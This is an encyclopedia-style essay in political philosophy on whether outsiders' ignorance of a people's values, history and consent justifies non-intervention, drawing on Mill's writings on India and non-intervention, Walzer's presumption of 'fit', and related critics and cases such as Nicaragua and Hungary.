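# Outsiders' ignorance of a community's internal life as a ground for non-intervention

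## What is the objection that outsiders know too little to intervene?

Non-intervention is the principle that, except in special cases, outsiders should not force, threaten or manipulate a country into changing or keeping its policies or institutions. States widely profess this principle but have often broken it. India sent troops into East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) in 1971, and in 1979 Vietnam went into Cambodia and Tanzania into Uganda. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* lists these among the cases that scholars still discuss, along with Rwanda in 1994, where no outside force stopped the killing of nearly a million people in three months.

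Philosophers who defend non-intervention usually point to the selfish motives of interveners, the destruction that wars bring, or a people's right to run its own affairs. Some also argue that foreigners are badly placed to judge what should be done in a country because they grew up elsewhere and see its quarrels and loyalties from a distance. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wrote of colonial rulers that "Foreigners do not feel with the people". The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, argued that foreigners' ignorance of a country's history is a reason to presume that its government suits it. Part of this objection's appeal is that one can accept it without believing that states have rights, or that one regime is as good as another.

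### Intervention and self-determination

In *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* (1996), the philosopher Jeff McMahan defined intervention as an outside agent's use of coercion, compulsion or manipulation to bring about or prevent changes in a state's policies or practices. In his example, a parent who threatens to spank a child for leaving his room coerces him, because the child still chooses, while a parent who locks the door compels him. Between states, a threat to bomb a ministry would be coercion and the bombing would be compulsion. Manipulation requires neither, and McMahan's examples are a state that secretly bribes another state's officials or plants agents who can dictate what its newspapers print.

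An act counts as intervention on this definition only if the agent intends the change, even if the attempt fails. Defence against one state's attack on another does not count. McMahan's narrower usage also excludes helping a government against its domestic opponents, although many people would call that intervention. He left some borderline cases open, such as foreign aid with demands attached.

Much of the literature deals with a narrower category, humanitarian intervention, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the use of military force, without the target government's agreement, to stop grave abuses for which that government is responsible. The wider definition matters here because an argument against sending armies may simply be an argument against war, whereas a bribe is cheap and kills nobody. The wider definition also covers manipulation, which works best when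 the outsider knows the country well. Leaving it out would hide the cases in which an outsider's knowledge is most worrying.

Self-determination is a people's control over its own political life. *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, by the political theorist Anna Stilz (2015), starts from the two international human rights covenants of 1966, which declare that all peoples have a right to self-determination and that by virtue of this right they "freely determine their political status". McMahan distinguished three ideas in the term: having a state of one's own, having effective control over the matters essential to the group's life, and having a democracy. He took control to be the core idea. A people can have a state without such control, as the Czechs and Poles did throughout the Cold War, when the Soviet Union dominated both. Democracy is a further good that a people in control of its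 own affairs may lack. McMahan cites a character in Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians*, a committed enemy of the Haitian dictator Duvalier, who thinks he might fight for Duvalier if the US Marines landed, because the dictator is at least Haitian.

### The argument in premises

With these terms in hand, the ignorance argument runs as follows.

1. An outside agent should not intervene in a people's political life unless it can judge well what ought to be done there.
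2. To judge this well, it must know the people's values, their history, and what they consent to.
3. Outside agents do not know these things, or do not know them well enough.
4. So outside agents should not intervene.

Each item in the second premise matters for a different reason. An outsider who doesn't know what people value cannot tell whether a change would count as an improvement for them. Their history affects which institutions they will obey and which old quarrels a new constitution would reopen. Their consent concerns whether they want the change, given the sacrifices it requires and who is offering to help.

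The third premise is empirical and could be true of one outsider but false of another. The first premise is a moral claim, and it is less obvious than it looks. Jonathan Parry (2025), in *The Ethics of Humanitarian Intervention*, describes a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious and will come to harm without a blood transfusion. Most people think the doctors may give the transfusion even if they know nothing about what the patient believes or wants. So ignorance is not always a reason to leave someone alone. A defender of the argument has to explain why a foreign government should hold back when a doctor in an emergency need not, and the explanation will probably appeal to how much damage an intervener can do.

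An outsider might want to know whether a community consents to an intervention for two reasons. The first is that people who live in a place are likely to be good judges of whether an intervention would improve their situation, so their support is evidence that it would. Parry calls this the epistemic value of consent. The second reason, which he thinks is more central, is that people have authority over their own lives. In his example, Angie is attacking Vicky, Robert could defend her, and Vicky competently refuses his help. Many people think Robert would be wrong to step in, and their reason is not that Vicky knows more than he does about the chances of a rescue.

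A foreigner who says he does not know what a people consents to may mean that he lacks evidence about what would be good for them, or that he does not know whether he has their permission. Finding out what they consent to would settle both questions, but he might learn that they refuse permission.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave an example that shows how much can depend on knowing what another person wants. An official sees someone about to cross a bridge that the official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, however, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, and the official should only warn him. A foreign government that plans to change another people's constitution for their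 benefit is nearly always in the second situation. It cannot be sure of the danger, and it has to guess how much the people would risk for what they are pursuing.

### Three jobs that ignorance can do

People who accept the premises may still have different things in mind, because ignorance can count against an intervener in at least three ways.

An outsider's ignorance can make an intervention likely to fail. An outsider who misreads a country will back the wrong faction or impose a law that nobody obeys. Suppose that, compared with leaving the country alone, an intervention does 10 units of good if the outsider has understood the country correctly and 30 units of harm if not. The intervention is then worth attempting only if the outsider has a better than three in four chance of being right. In general, the chance must exceed H/(G + H), where G is the good done by success and H is the harm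 done by failure. This kind of objection weakens steadily as the outsider learns more. It also applies to natives, since the same calculation holds for a badly informed local faction.

Ignorance can also support a rebuttable presumption in favour of leaving a people alone. One must assume that such a presumption is true until strong enough evidence defeats it, as a court assumes that a defendant is innocent. The court's presumption does not depend on how many defendants are innocent, and the presumption against intervening is likewise more than an estimate of the odds. An outsider who thought it 60 per cent likely that a people would welcome the fall of its ruler would still have to wait for better evidence. But ignorance alone cannot determine which way the presumption should run. Someone who knew only that a country was a dictatorship might just as well presume that its subjects wanted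 to be rid of it. Some other reason must settle the direction, and for Walzer it was the respect that foreigners owe to a historic community.

The most drastic form of the objection is that outsiders have no standing to judge, even tentatively, because they know too little. In *Trying Out One's New Sword* (1981), the English philosopher Mary Midgley called this view moral isolationism, the claim that we can never understand another culture well enough to judge it. Her test case was a classical Japanese verb meaning to try out one's new sword on a chance wayfarer. When a foreigner calls the custom brutal, someone usually protests that he has no right to criticise it, then explains the ideals of discipline and devotion behind it. The protester therefore assumes that foreigners can understand the custom, and hopes to give them a more favourable view of it. Midgley added that moral isolationism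 would rule out praise as well as blame, and would leave us with nothing to compare our own society against.

"Understanding has degrees," she wrote, and this seems enough to refute the isolationist. If outsiders can know more or less about a community, their verdicts deserve more or less trust, and the question is again how likely intervention is to fail and how strong the presumption against it should be. But her conclusion covers only judging, by which she meant forming an opinion and expressing it if asked, not sending troops or paying bribes. One can agree with her and still hold that outsiders may judge but may not act. Walzer held a similar view, that foreigners may argue that citizens owe their state nothing but may not go to war on the basis of that argument. Whether that restriction comes from ignorance is a separate question.

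### Ignorance and its neighbours

Consider two doctors. One has a feverish patient who wants treatment and a drug that usually works, but she has no record of his allergies or of what else he is taking. She should hold back for now, and once the record arrives she can go ahead. The other doctor has treated her patient for twenty years and knows that the drug would cure him. He knows it too, and he has said no. There is nothing further for her to read. (The example needs a patient who is well informed and free to answer. As Parry points out, a refusal that rests on false beliefs or on someone else's threats may not bind the doctor.)

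The second doctor has a value-based ground for not intervening, that is, a reason that would hold even if the outsider's judgement were correct. Overriding the patient would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. Stilz uses the history of colonial reform to argue that the same kind of reason applies to whole peoples. Many critics of forced labour and other abuses accepted colonial rule itself and wanted to reform it, and in 1919 the League of Nations established a Mandate System meant to ensure that colonial powers governed in the interest of native populations. Stilz expects that most people would still find colonial rule objectionable even if the reformers had succeeded and a foreign government really did protect its subjects' basic rights, though she concedes that a committed opponent could deny that such a regime is objectionable. She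 explains the objection by saying that people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of the benefits, and have an interest in deciding together how to order their common life.

Value-based grounds for non-intervention also have limits. McMahan argues that a right of self-determination does not cover everything a government does to its own citizens, because a government and the minority it persecutes are not a single self choosing to harm itself.

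Two more objections often accompany the argument from ignorance. The first is that outsiders are partial. McMahan writes that most actual military interventions serve the interests of the intervening state, and that even a state with a good cause is almost certain to exploit its advantage. More knowledge would not remove this partiality and might make it more harmful, just as a doctor paid by a drug's manufacturer might use a fuller patient file to sell more of the drug. The second objection is about the harm force can do. An intervention may kill more people than it saves, draw in rival powers, or use an army where a gentler method had as good a chance of working. Ignorance makes such harms harder to estimate, but they would be just as serious if everyone could foresee them exactly.

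So there are four kinds of ground: ignorance, partiality, cost and value. Writers seldom distinguish them, and often have no reason to, since in practice they tend to support the same conclusion. Mill used two of them in a single paragraph of *On Liberty*. He wrote that the most ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about his own feelings and circumstances, and that those who overrule him must rely on general presumptions they are likely to misapply. A few lines later he called the person "the final judge" in his own concerns, which could be true even of someone who judged badly. Elsewhere in the book he distinguished the grounds clearly, arguing that restrictions on trade are wrong solely because they fail to produce the results people want from them, whereas a ban on importing opium into China infringes the buyer's liberty.

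Walzer's case for non-intervention also has more than one basis. In *Revolution and Intervention*, Massimo Renzo distinguishes two of Walzer's arguments. One appeals to an oppressed people's right to decide whether, when and how to rebel, and the other to what outsiders must presume about that people's government. Charles Beitz, one of the critics Walzer was answering, writes in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009) that collective self-determination is the central value in Walzer's conception. If Beitz is right, Walzer's case may depend less on outsiders' ignorance than his remarks about foreigners suggest.

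### A test for telling them apart

One way to find out what an objection depends on is to imagine a case where one of its possible grounds is absent. Walzer did this with the costs of force, inventing a case without violence so that he could consider the integrity of a community alone. The same test for ignorance is to suppose that the outsider knows everything relevant about the people concerned, and ask whether the objection to intervening still holds. If it doesn't, it depended on ignorance; otherwise it has some other support, whether or not the person who raised it had noticed.

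If we imagine that a state has learned everything about its neighbour, the rest of the case must stay the same. The state is no less selfish, its weapons are just as destructive, and the neighbour still has not consented. We should also consider each objection separately, because an intervention can be wrong for two reasons and remain wrong when one of them is removed.

An objection that fails the test may still be a good one while outsiders are ignorant. Its defenders would only have to accept that it weakens as outsiders learn more. No human outsider could come close to knowing everything about a people, so it helps to imagine the outsider as a fully informed AI, one that has every fact about them.

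## Why did Mill think foreigners judge another people's affairs badly?

The outsiders in *On Liberty* are a person's own neighbours and fellow citizens. Mill expected them to judge badly what is good for him, even though they share his language and laws, because they know his circumstances less well and have far less at stake in his welfare than he does.

Mill expected a majority to be right more often than not about people's duties to others, because its members only have to judge how some kind of conduct would affect themselves. When they make laws about conduct that affects nobody else, they have to guess what is good for other people, and he thought they were as likely to guess wrong as right. Often they consult only their own tastes. A Muslim majority that banned pork, to take one of his examples, would be acting on real disgust, but that disgust would not help it understand the people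 who wanted to eat pork. Mill wrote that the strongest argument against the public interfering in personal conduct is that, when it does, the odds are that it interferes "wrongly, and in the wrong place".

### From persons to states

A century later, political theorists extended the argument to states. Benn and Peters (1965), in *Principles of political thought*, first published in 1959 under another title, based the duty not to interfere on the assumption that a state's members will generally do better if outsiders leave them to settle their own claims. Vincent (1974), in *Nonintervention and International Order*, argued similarly and concluded that non-intervention can and must survive as a rule between states. All three doubted that an intervening state would be impartial, and added that a state is in any case more likely than any other to know its own best interests.

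The argument is weaker when applied to states than to persons. A person knows that he is in pain without asking anybody, but no government has that kind of access to its citizens. A minister in the capital learns about a fisherman's life from reports, much as a minister in another country would. In *On Liberty*, the government is itself one of the ignorant outsiders. If Mill's argument shows that foreigners should not improve the fisherman against his will, it shows the same about the fisherman's own rulers. Excluding only foreigners therefore requires a further reason to think that fellow nationals understand one another better. Beitz later objected that whether they do is an empirical question.

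Mill made little use of outsiders' ignorance when he discussed a whole community in *On Liberty*. His example was the Mormons, who had settled in the American desert and practised polygamy. A writer of the time had proposed a "civilizade" to end the practice. Mill disapproved of polygamy as strongly as anyone, and he thought he understood why women accepted it: custom taught them that marriage was the one thing they needed, so many would rather be one of several wives than no wife at all. He still opposed the expedition because the Mormons had left the countries that disliked their doctrines, they attacked nobody, and the wives had not asked for outside help. His opposition was conditional on the Mormons letting anyone who was dissatisfied leave. He alluded to ignorance, if at all, only in his cautious remark that the people directly concerned "appear to be satisfied".

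### How foreign rulers go wrong

Mill gave the missing reason in chapter XVIII of *Considerations on Representative Government*, where he discussed how Britain should govern India. Ruling a country is a much larger task than a single intervention, but an outsider who wants to replace one law or one ruler needs much of the same knowledge.

People usually predict how others will react to a measure by imagining their own reaction. This works well enough among people who grew up with the same habits. Mill thought foreigners could not use their own reactions to predict those of the people they govern.

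His best example is the demand, made by many people in England, that government schools in India teach the Bible to pupils who chose it, or whose parents did. Mill granted that they meant only to be just, and that the plan seemed perfectly fair to other religions from a European point of view. But he predicted that Indian parents would assume a government puts paid officials to work only when it has a goal, and that only a feeble government pursues a goal half-heartedly. They would conclude that the schools were using improper means to make their children Christians, or at least outcasts from Hinduism. No promise would persuade them otherwise, though the schools' complete failure to convert anyone might. Mill thought any success in converting pupils would endanger public education in India and perhaps British rule.

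To explain the parents' fear, Mill reminded his readers that an English Protestant would not readily send his children to a Catholic seminary, whatever the priests promised. He was still asking readers to consult their own feelings, but about a more comparable case. A foreigner's intuitions may therefore be of some use once someone who knows the country tells him which of his own experiences to compare. But this depends on the adviser's judgment, and Mill himself made sweeping claims about what no "Asiatic" would ever believe.

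Mill thought foreigners misread the English in similar ways. In a passage of his essay on non-intervention that The Spectator quoted in December 1859, he complained that they took every exception to England's ordinary conduct as a sign of its real purposes. They also believed English statesmen who professed low motives, not realising that Englishmen are so shy of claiming virtues that they will claim vices instead. These foreigners had plenty of evidence, since the speeches were public, but they did not know how to interpret it.

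A foreign official must also learn slowly, by study and experience, what a native of average ability knows "as it were by instinct". The native has known the country's laws, customs and social relations since childhood, but they are strange to the official. Mill thought that even a diligent official would learn them imperfectly.

In the meantime the official depends on local people for most of his detailed knowledge, but he would need some of that knowledge already to tell which of them are honest. The population also suspects him and probably dislikes him, people seldom approach him unless they want something, and he is inclined to think that the most submissive are the most trustworthy. In a district of 10 landlords and 90 tenants with a law that limits rents, for example, all 10 landlords might come to him to complain about the law, while only three tenants dare to come and defend it.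 He would hear more than three complaints for every defence, even though nine in ten people support the law. Hearing from more visitors would not correct this if the same sort of people kept coming.

Suspicion also changes the effects of a foreigner's measures. A Bible lesson that parents would tolerate from people they trusted may cause a revolt when a conqueror offers it. An official who understood the parents perfectly could foresee this and drop the plan, but he could not make it work, because they would still distrust him. So some of the difficulties in Mill's chapter would remain even if the foreigner were no longer ignorant.

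### The public at home

The officials in India answered to Parliament and the public in Britain, who knew even less about India than the officials did. According to Mill, the British public did not know enough even to suspect what made India prosper or decline. He said its interventions were "almost always in the wrong place", nearly the same words he had used about meddling neighbours.

The public mostly stepped in either to impose English ideas, as with the Bible lessons, or to support English settlers. The settlers had friends at home and access to the press, and readers found their complaints easy to believe. Appeals on behalf of Indians tended to be misdirected as well, because only powerful Indians could make themselves heard in London. Mill mentions deposed tyrants, whom the British kept in as much splendour as before, and landholders who resented any attempt to protect the masses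 from their extortion.

Some of the bad judgment comes from partiality. The settlers lived in India, but Mill complained that they despised its people and wanted to exploit them. Their partiality did more damage because the public in Britain could check very little of what they said. Mill concluded that answering to the people one governs is the best security for good government, while answering to anybody else is as likely to do harm as good. He allowed that public debate in Britain had one benefit, since it forced officials to defend themselves and one or two people in the audience might know enough to judge the defence. A democracy that intervenes abroad today is in much the same position, because its leaders answer to voters who will not have to live with the results.

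### Experts instead of withdrawal

Mill did not conclude from this that the British should leave India. He believed that some peoples were not yet capable of representative government, and that foreign rule over them was legitimate if it did the most to help them advance. He admitted that such rule was despotism, so he wanted the rulers to know as much as possible about their subjects.

Mill therefore proposed to leave India's administration to a permanent body of specialists. Recruits would be chosen by competitive examination, go out to India young, start in the lowest posts and rise only as far as their ability justified. The government in London could still inspect the body's work and veto its decisions. Because these officials would spend their careers on India and have no duty except to the people they governed, Mill hoped this would reduce partiality as well as ignorance. He made an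 exception for the Viceroy, who should come from outside the service and have great general ability. Such a person could recognise whose local expertise to trust and use it without sharing the prejudices of the service.

Mill's model was the East India Company, the chartered company through which Britain ruled India until 1858. According to Alexander Brady's introduction to *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVIII* (1977), Mill's father got him a clerkship there in 1823, and Mill rose to high office over the next thirty-five years. He knew from experience how such a body worked, but he was also recommending the kind of institution that had employed him for most of his adult life, so readers may want to discount his praise of it.

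In the chapter on India, Mill accepted the ignorance argument's premise that outsiders know too little, but not its conclusion that they should not intervene. He thought training could partly remedy their ignorance, although he conceded that "real good government" was impossible under such conditions.

Mill wrote that England had long meddled in the internal affairs of its settler colonies according to its own ideas of what was good for them, until a rebellion in Canada persuaded it to stop. He thought that England and these colonies had only "a most imperfect knowledge" of each other's minds, and he approved of letting the colonies govern themselves. Yet by his own account the English public knew far less about Indians. If ignorance had decided the matter, the case for leaving would have been stronger in India than in Canada. Mill treated the two differently because he believed that Canadians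 were ready for self-government and Indians were not. That belief was an outsider's judgement about another people, and his own chapter gives reasons to distrust such judgements.

### What a struggle proves and what it teaches

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), Mill asked whether a free country may help another people overthrow its own rulers. He answered "as a general rule, No", because there can seldom be any assurance that intervention, even if successful, would be good for the people themselves. He applied this rule to Europe and similar nations, but not to peoples he called "barbarians".

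Mill thought the only test of real value for whether a people is fit for free institutions is whether enough of them to win are willing to face labour and danger for their liberation. Petitions and speeches take little effort or risk, and an outsider who relies on them has the same trouble with informants that Mill described in India. Willingness to risk one's life is harder to fake. The contest also resembles what a free government will face later, when a general or a group of conspirators tries to seize power. Mill argued that a people that cannot defeat its domestic oppressors now will not keep its freedom from the next ones.

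A calculation with invented numbers shows how the test would work. Suppose that half of the peoples who demand free institutions could maintain them. Of those who could, 60 per cent would win a revolution without help, and of those who could not, 10 per cent would. An outsider who sees a people win unaided should then raise his estimate that it can keep its freedom from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. But if a foreign army guarantees victory to every rebellion it joins, winning with its help is no evidence that a people can keep its freedom. The test also misses many peoples who could maintain free institutions. A people that loses without help still has a 31 per cent chance of being able to maintain them, and it may have lost only because its ruler had a good army.

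Mill's second claim is easily confused with the first. He considered the objection that people cannot learn the virtues of free citizens while enslaved, so they must become free before they can be fit for freedom. He replied that this would be conclusive if intervention really gave them freedom, but that a people seldom keeps freedom that others have won for it. He thought these virtues were most likely to appear during a people's own struggle for freedom, because people grow attached to what they have fought for, and those who make sacrifices for their country learn to put its interest above their own.

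The first claim is about what outsiders can find out, while the second is about how the struggle changes the people who take part in it. Similarly, a school exam shows the teacher what the pupils know and also makes them study. A teacher who could read minds would not need the results, but the pupils would still need to study. An outsider who already knew that a people wanted freedom and could keep it would not need Mill's test, but if that people still lacked the necessary virtues, his knowledge would not help them develop those virtues.

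Mill's second claim is that intervention would deprive a people of something useful, so it does not depend on a right to self-determination either. A well-informed outsider could weigh that loss against the deaths that a long struggle would cause. *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009) stresses how much the arguments both for and against intervention rest on consequences. Both of Mill's claims are generalisations about how revolutions turn out, and he qualified them. He admitted that peoples who free themselves often lose their freedom again, and he said that helping them can "seldom", rather than never, be right.

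Mill also described an intervention that had turned out unexpectedly well. England had intervened in a conflict in Portugal just as the popular party gained the advantage, and it seemed to be dishonestly backing the government against the people. Within a few years the leaders of the rebellion were serving the throne as ministers, and Mill judged that the intervention had healed the country. The case supports his view that nobody can be sure of the result beforehand, but it also shows that the unforeseen result can be good as well as harmful.

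Mill's main exception concerns foreign domination. A people may love freedom and be well able to use it, yet be too weak to defeat a much stronger nation. Helping them then restores a balance that outsiders have upset. His example was Hungary, which rose against Austrian rule in 1848. Mill was unsure whether England should have joined the Hungarians against Austria alone. But by the time Russia sent troops to help Austria crush them, they had shown that they were likely to win, and he wrote that England could then honourably have threatened to take their side. The Hungarians had nearly passed his test when foreigners stopped them, so England no longer had to guess whether they valued freedom.

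### Cobden's objection without ignorance

In *Nonintervention*, Richard Cobden, an MP and campaigner for free trade, told Parliament that he thought he knew more about the Hungarians and Italians than most people in the country, and that he had sympathised with their struggles. He nevertheless held that no state has a right to interfere by force in another's domestic concerns without its consent, "even to confer a benefit on it". On this view, an outsider who understands the country and has a good cause still needs its consent.

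Cobden also had practical reasons, as he believed non-intervention was the surest guarantee of peace and progress. He pointed to the Hungarian leader Lajos Kossuth, who had fled to Turkey. Austria and Russia demanded that the Turks hand him over, but according to Cobden, the Tsar gave up his claim before the British government's messenger arrived. Cobden credited the public outcry in western Europe, which he thought was powerful because the demand broke an accepted law protecting political refugees. He hoped a firm rule against intervention would eventually have the same force. Mill was less patient and wanted free states to enforce the rule, by war if they prudently could.

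Cobden also reported that the Hungarians and Italians said they did not need English help and asked only for a principle that would keep other foreigners out. For Hungary he relied on "the leading men", and a reader of Mill's chapter on India might ask how many other Hungarians had the chance to speak to an English politician. His rule also raises a difficulty because it requires the consent of the state, and the recognised state in Hungary was Austria, which was fighting on the same side as the Russians.

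## How does Walzer get from foreigners' ignorance to a duty to stay out?

Like Cobden, Walzer gives recognised states a claim against invasion, even if they are tyrannies. But he bases the claim on an assumption foreigners have to make about a government and its people, which he thinks a revolt like Hungary's would disprove. He first set out his position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), a book on the morality of war, and wrote *The Moral Standing of States* after four critics complained that the book sheltered dictators.

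Walzer thinks that citizens' obligations are to one another, under a shared understanding that takes shape over generations. They owe a government nothing merely because it rules them. It is their instrument for defending their common life, and if it turns on them, they may rebel. Walzer therefore has to explain why foreigners may not treat such a government as an outlaw too.

### From ignorance to a ban on invasion

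Walzer starts from the claim that citizens face a government, whereas foreigners face a state, which he defines as the union of a people and its government. A foreigner who wants to treat a ruler as a mere gang leader has to deny that this union exists, and Walzer thinks the foreigner can only speculate about that. He does not know enough of the country's history, and he has no direct experience of the loyalties and resentments that strengthen or weaken the union. He can read that the ruler has closed the newspapers without knowing whether villagers see the ruler as a usurper or as the man who ended the last civil war.

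So foreigners have to presume, at least at first, that there is a "fit" between the community and its government, rather than act on knowledge or judgement. Fit is the degree to which a government represents the political life of its people and rules them in accordance with their own traditions. It does not require democracy, so a king whose subjects have never voted may fit them well enough.

Walzer derives a second presumption from this one, that citizens would feel obliged to resist a foreign army's attack, and would resist, because they value their community as other people value theirs. Here the foreigner does rely on knowledge, but only of a very general kind. Mill had warned officials in India against predicting other people's reactions from their own. Walzer asks foreigners to make such a prediction about one reaction, attachment to one's own country, which he evidently considers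 common enough to be a safe guess.

Walzer writes that the expectation of resistance "establishes the ban on invasion". The core of an invader's crime is that he forces people to risk their lives for their rights. The crime is smaller if they choose civil resistance instead of fighting. If nobody defends the state, the invasion is something less than aggression and perhaps no crime, and it would be odd to accuse troops of anything if a clear majority welcomed them. But foreigners must decide whether to invade before they know how people will react, and Walzer is almost certain that such a welcome will come only in a few special circumstances.

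People can be ready to fight an invader without approving of their own government, as Greene's enemy of Duvalier shows. Suppose eight in ten people want their ruler gone, but four in ten would still take up arms against a foreign army. Walzer would call the invasion aggression, because he asks only that "substantial numbers" believe themselves bound to fight and are prepared to do so, whatever their reasons. A foreigner who discovered how much people hated the ruler would have strong evidence against fit but still no permission to invade. Walzer presents the expectation of resistance as a consequence of fit, but people may well resist without fit.

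The appeal to resistance also applies only to armed invasion, since people can't resist a bribe they don't know about. Walzer was writing about war and did not mean to forbid all diplomatic and economic pressure, but he held that his arguments rule out any outside determination of a country's constitution. His example was a chemical in the water supply that would painlessly turn Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. The ban on such hidden methods must rest on something other than the resistance an invader can expect.

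### Two audiences for legitimacy

A government can thus be legitimate abroad and illegitimate at home. Walzer explains this by distinguishing two audiences for arguments about legitimacy.

Citizens have to decide whether to put up with their government. Democrats can tell them that only a narrow range of governments is acceptable, and that the subjects of any other kind are free to rebel, whether or not they think they are. But those subjects are equally free not to. They may expect a rebellion to fail, be loyal to the leader, or feel what John Locke called people's "slowness and aversion" to giving up an old constitution. Foreigners can join this argument, but only citizens may act on its conclusion.

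Walzer accepts a much wider range of governments when the question is whether foreigners should intervene. A people's habits, religious convictions and political culture now count, because they help to explain why its state takes the form it does. Even states he calls "objectively illegitimate" have repeatedly rallied their subjects against invaders, and he takes this as a sign of some fit between the people and their state, though not a democratic one. He concludes that foreign officials must act as if such a state were legitimate, whether or not they believe it is.

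Walzer thinks that rebellion belongs to a country's citizens. Similarly, a woman's friends can tell her to leave her husband, and they may be right, but they cannot file for divorce on her behalf. One critic asked how an attack aimed only at a tyrant could take from his subjects any right that he had not already taken. Walzer answered that the subjects each still have a right of revolution, which they may use or not, and that an invader settles the matter for them according to his own ideas of justice and prudence.

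In Walzer's account, the foreigner knows a lot and may know that the government holds no elections. Walzer agrees that the foreigner can argue from this that the government does not represent its people, whatever they think. But the foreigner does not know how the people themselves regard it.

Walzer's use of "fit" blurs this distinction. In the notes to *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, Beitz points out that Walzer first treats fit as something outsiders must presume, then as the standard that makes a state legitimate, and finally as something a state may have even though it is objectively illegitimate. Beitz suspects there is only one kind of legitimacy, which Walzer tells outsiders to assume.

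The choice of meaning affects how easily evidence could defeat the presumption. If foreigners must presume that a government meets democratic standards, they will often know the presumption is false, since Walzer himself says most of the world's governments are tyrannical. They will usually be right if they need only presume that the government has roots in the country's history and habits. But most people in a country may be glad to lose their government even if it has deep roots.

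### Signs that an outsider can read

Walzer allows foreigners to intervene only when the lack of fit is "radically apparent". His exceptions are mostly events that would make it apparent to someone with no inside knowledge.

One exception is active revolt by a nation inside a larger state or empire. The rebels' fighting shows that they reject the state, so foreigners don't have to interpret their speeches, and Walzer infers that the rebels will not resist an army that comes to help them. The revolt must first reach "certain proportions", which he does not specify. The political theorist Terry Nardin explains in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect* that secessionists who govern a territory and defend it by force have shown that they are independent in fact. Mill wanted a struggle to show whether a people could keep its freedom, and for Walzer it also shows that the existing state contains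 two peoples.

The other main exceptions are massacre and enslavement. In a 1980 essay, Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers of people. He wrote that India could have justified its intervention in East Pakistan by pointing to the millions of refugees as easily as to the tens of thousands of murdered men and women. He also wrote that his argument would permit intervention against governments that starve their own people. These cases reverse the usual presumption, because we can always assume that the victims, at least, condemn what is happening to them.

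An outsider can make this assumption without knowing anything about the victims' culture. He cannot be as sure about a law that censors the press or gives husbands authority over their wives, since some of the people it burdens may support it. Walzer therefore does not count "ordinary" oppression as grounds for intervention. He says that most states in history have been oppressive by democratic standards, but that their own people have not usually judged them by those standards.

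In *Nation and Universe*, Walzer (1989) suggested that some wrongs are easier to recognise from a distance than ordinary politics is to understand, because people develop ideas of a good life in many different ways, while evil is more uniform. Parents in different societies show concern for their children differently, but someone who knows what concern is can usually recognise neglect. He thought it similarly easy to see that British officials failed the Irish peasants during the famine of 1845–49, whatever the officials said they were doing.

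Nardin stresses that victims of a massacre do not have to fight before others may rescue them. This makes sense if the exceptions work as evidence, since the killing already indicates that the government does not fit its people. But Nardin also reports that Walzer later found his original picture too simple, because some atrocities come from deeply rooted attitudes or institutions, as seems to have happened in Rwanda. In such cases, a murderous government might fit much of its population quite well.

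Walzer's wording allows for this. He says foreigners should assume either that there is no fit or that there is no community. The *Introduction* (2009) to a journal symposium on his work quotes the corresponding passage from *Just and Unjust Wars*, where he says that when a government turns savagely on its people "we must doubt the very existence of a political community". This doubt sounds more like a refusal to let killers speak for the people they kill than an inference from evidence, which brings it close to McMahan's point about persecuted minorities.

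South Africa under apartheid was harder to interpret. Walzer relied on leaflets and political meetings in the United States, where activists described black South Africans as virtual slaves or as a nation fighting for its liberation. The South African government also called them a separate nation, as its excuse for denying them citizenship. Walzer thought either description might justify outside help. If black South Africans really were slaves in effect, he thought military intervention would be as justifiable as it would be for legal slaves. But he knew that people also speak of "wage slavery", so an outsider cannot take the word "slavery" alone as proof.

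Civil war provides a further exception. Once a foreign power has intervened on one side, others may help the other side, whatever the merits of either. This requires no judgement about the people, because outsiders need only see that foreign troops have arrived.

### Nicaragua between two campaigns

Walzer's main example of an ordinary tyranny is Nicaragua under the Somoza government. The Sandinista rebels had been fighting it for years when they were defeated in the civil war of August and September 1978. They took up arms again in the summer of 1979, and this time the government fell. One of Walzer's critics thought foreigners should have intervened in 1978 to save the rebels from defeat.

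Walzer points out that in the months in between, the rebels regrouped and rearmed, with some outside help, and negotiated with other opponents of Somoza to broaden their front. To win these allies, they had to commit themselves fairly explicitly to the kind of regime they would establish. A foreign rescue in September 1978 would have cut the bargaining short, and the intervening state would have settled the character of the new regime together with whichever rebel faction it chose to support. Walzer concluded that such a rescue would have violated the right of Nicaraguans as a group to shape their institutions, and the right of each of them to live under institutions shaped in that way.

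In September 1978, even the most expert foreigner could not have known the terms of this bargain, because the parties had not yet made it. More study could not have remedied this ignorance, as it could ignorance of a country's history. A gifted analyst might have predicted the terms, but if a foreign power had then installed a government on those terms, the rebels would have owed their position to that power and made no promises to other Nicaraguans.

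The delay gave Nicaraguans a broader coalition, but it also meant more months under Somoza and a second round of civil war. Walzer does not weigh the benefit against these harms. His example also depends on the rebels' later victory, since the bargain would not have shaped anything if they had lost again in 1979.

The Sandinistas never asked for foreign troops, only for equipment to match what the government received. Walzer believes a request for troops is usually an admission of weakness at home. He thinks rebels with the active and visible support of a clear majority could in principle invite a foreign army in, but by then they would no longer need one. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel drew nearly the opposite conclusion. According to *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, he thought an oppressed people's request for help might justify intervention because it showed that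 the state's unity had dissolved.

Walzer answers the objection that a better-armed minority could defeat a majority by arguing that armies are social institutions. Soldiers come from families and villages, and they will not fight long or with discipline for a regime without social support. He therefore takes a long insurrection as evidence of support for the rebels, and long resistance to it as evidence of support for the government. This evidence is useful where most people hide their opinions during the fighting, but it is weak, because a government could recruit its army from one favoured region and have little support elsewhere. Walzer concedes that support for a government may be passive or bewildered, and that morally irrelevant factors affect who wins. He adds that foreign troops are more irrelevant than any local factor, because their strength depends on the history and loyalties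 of another country.

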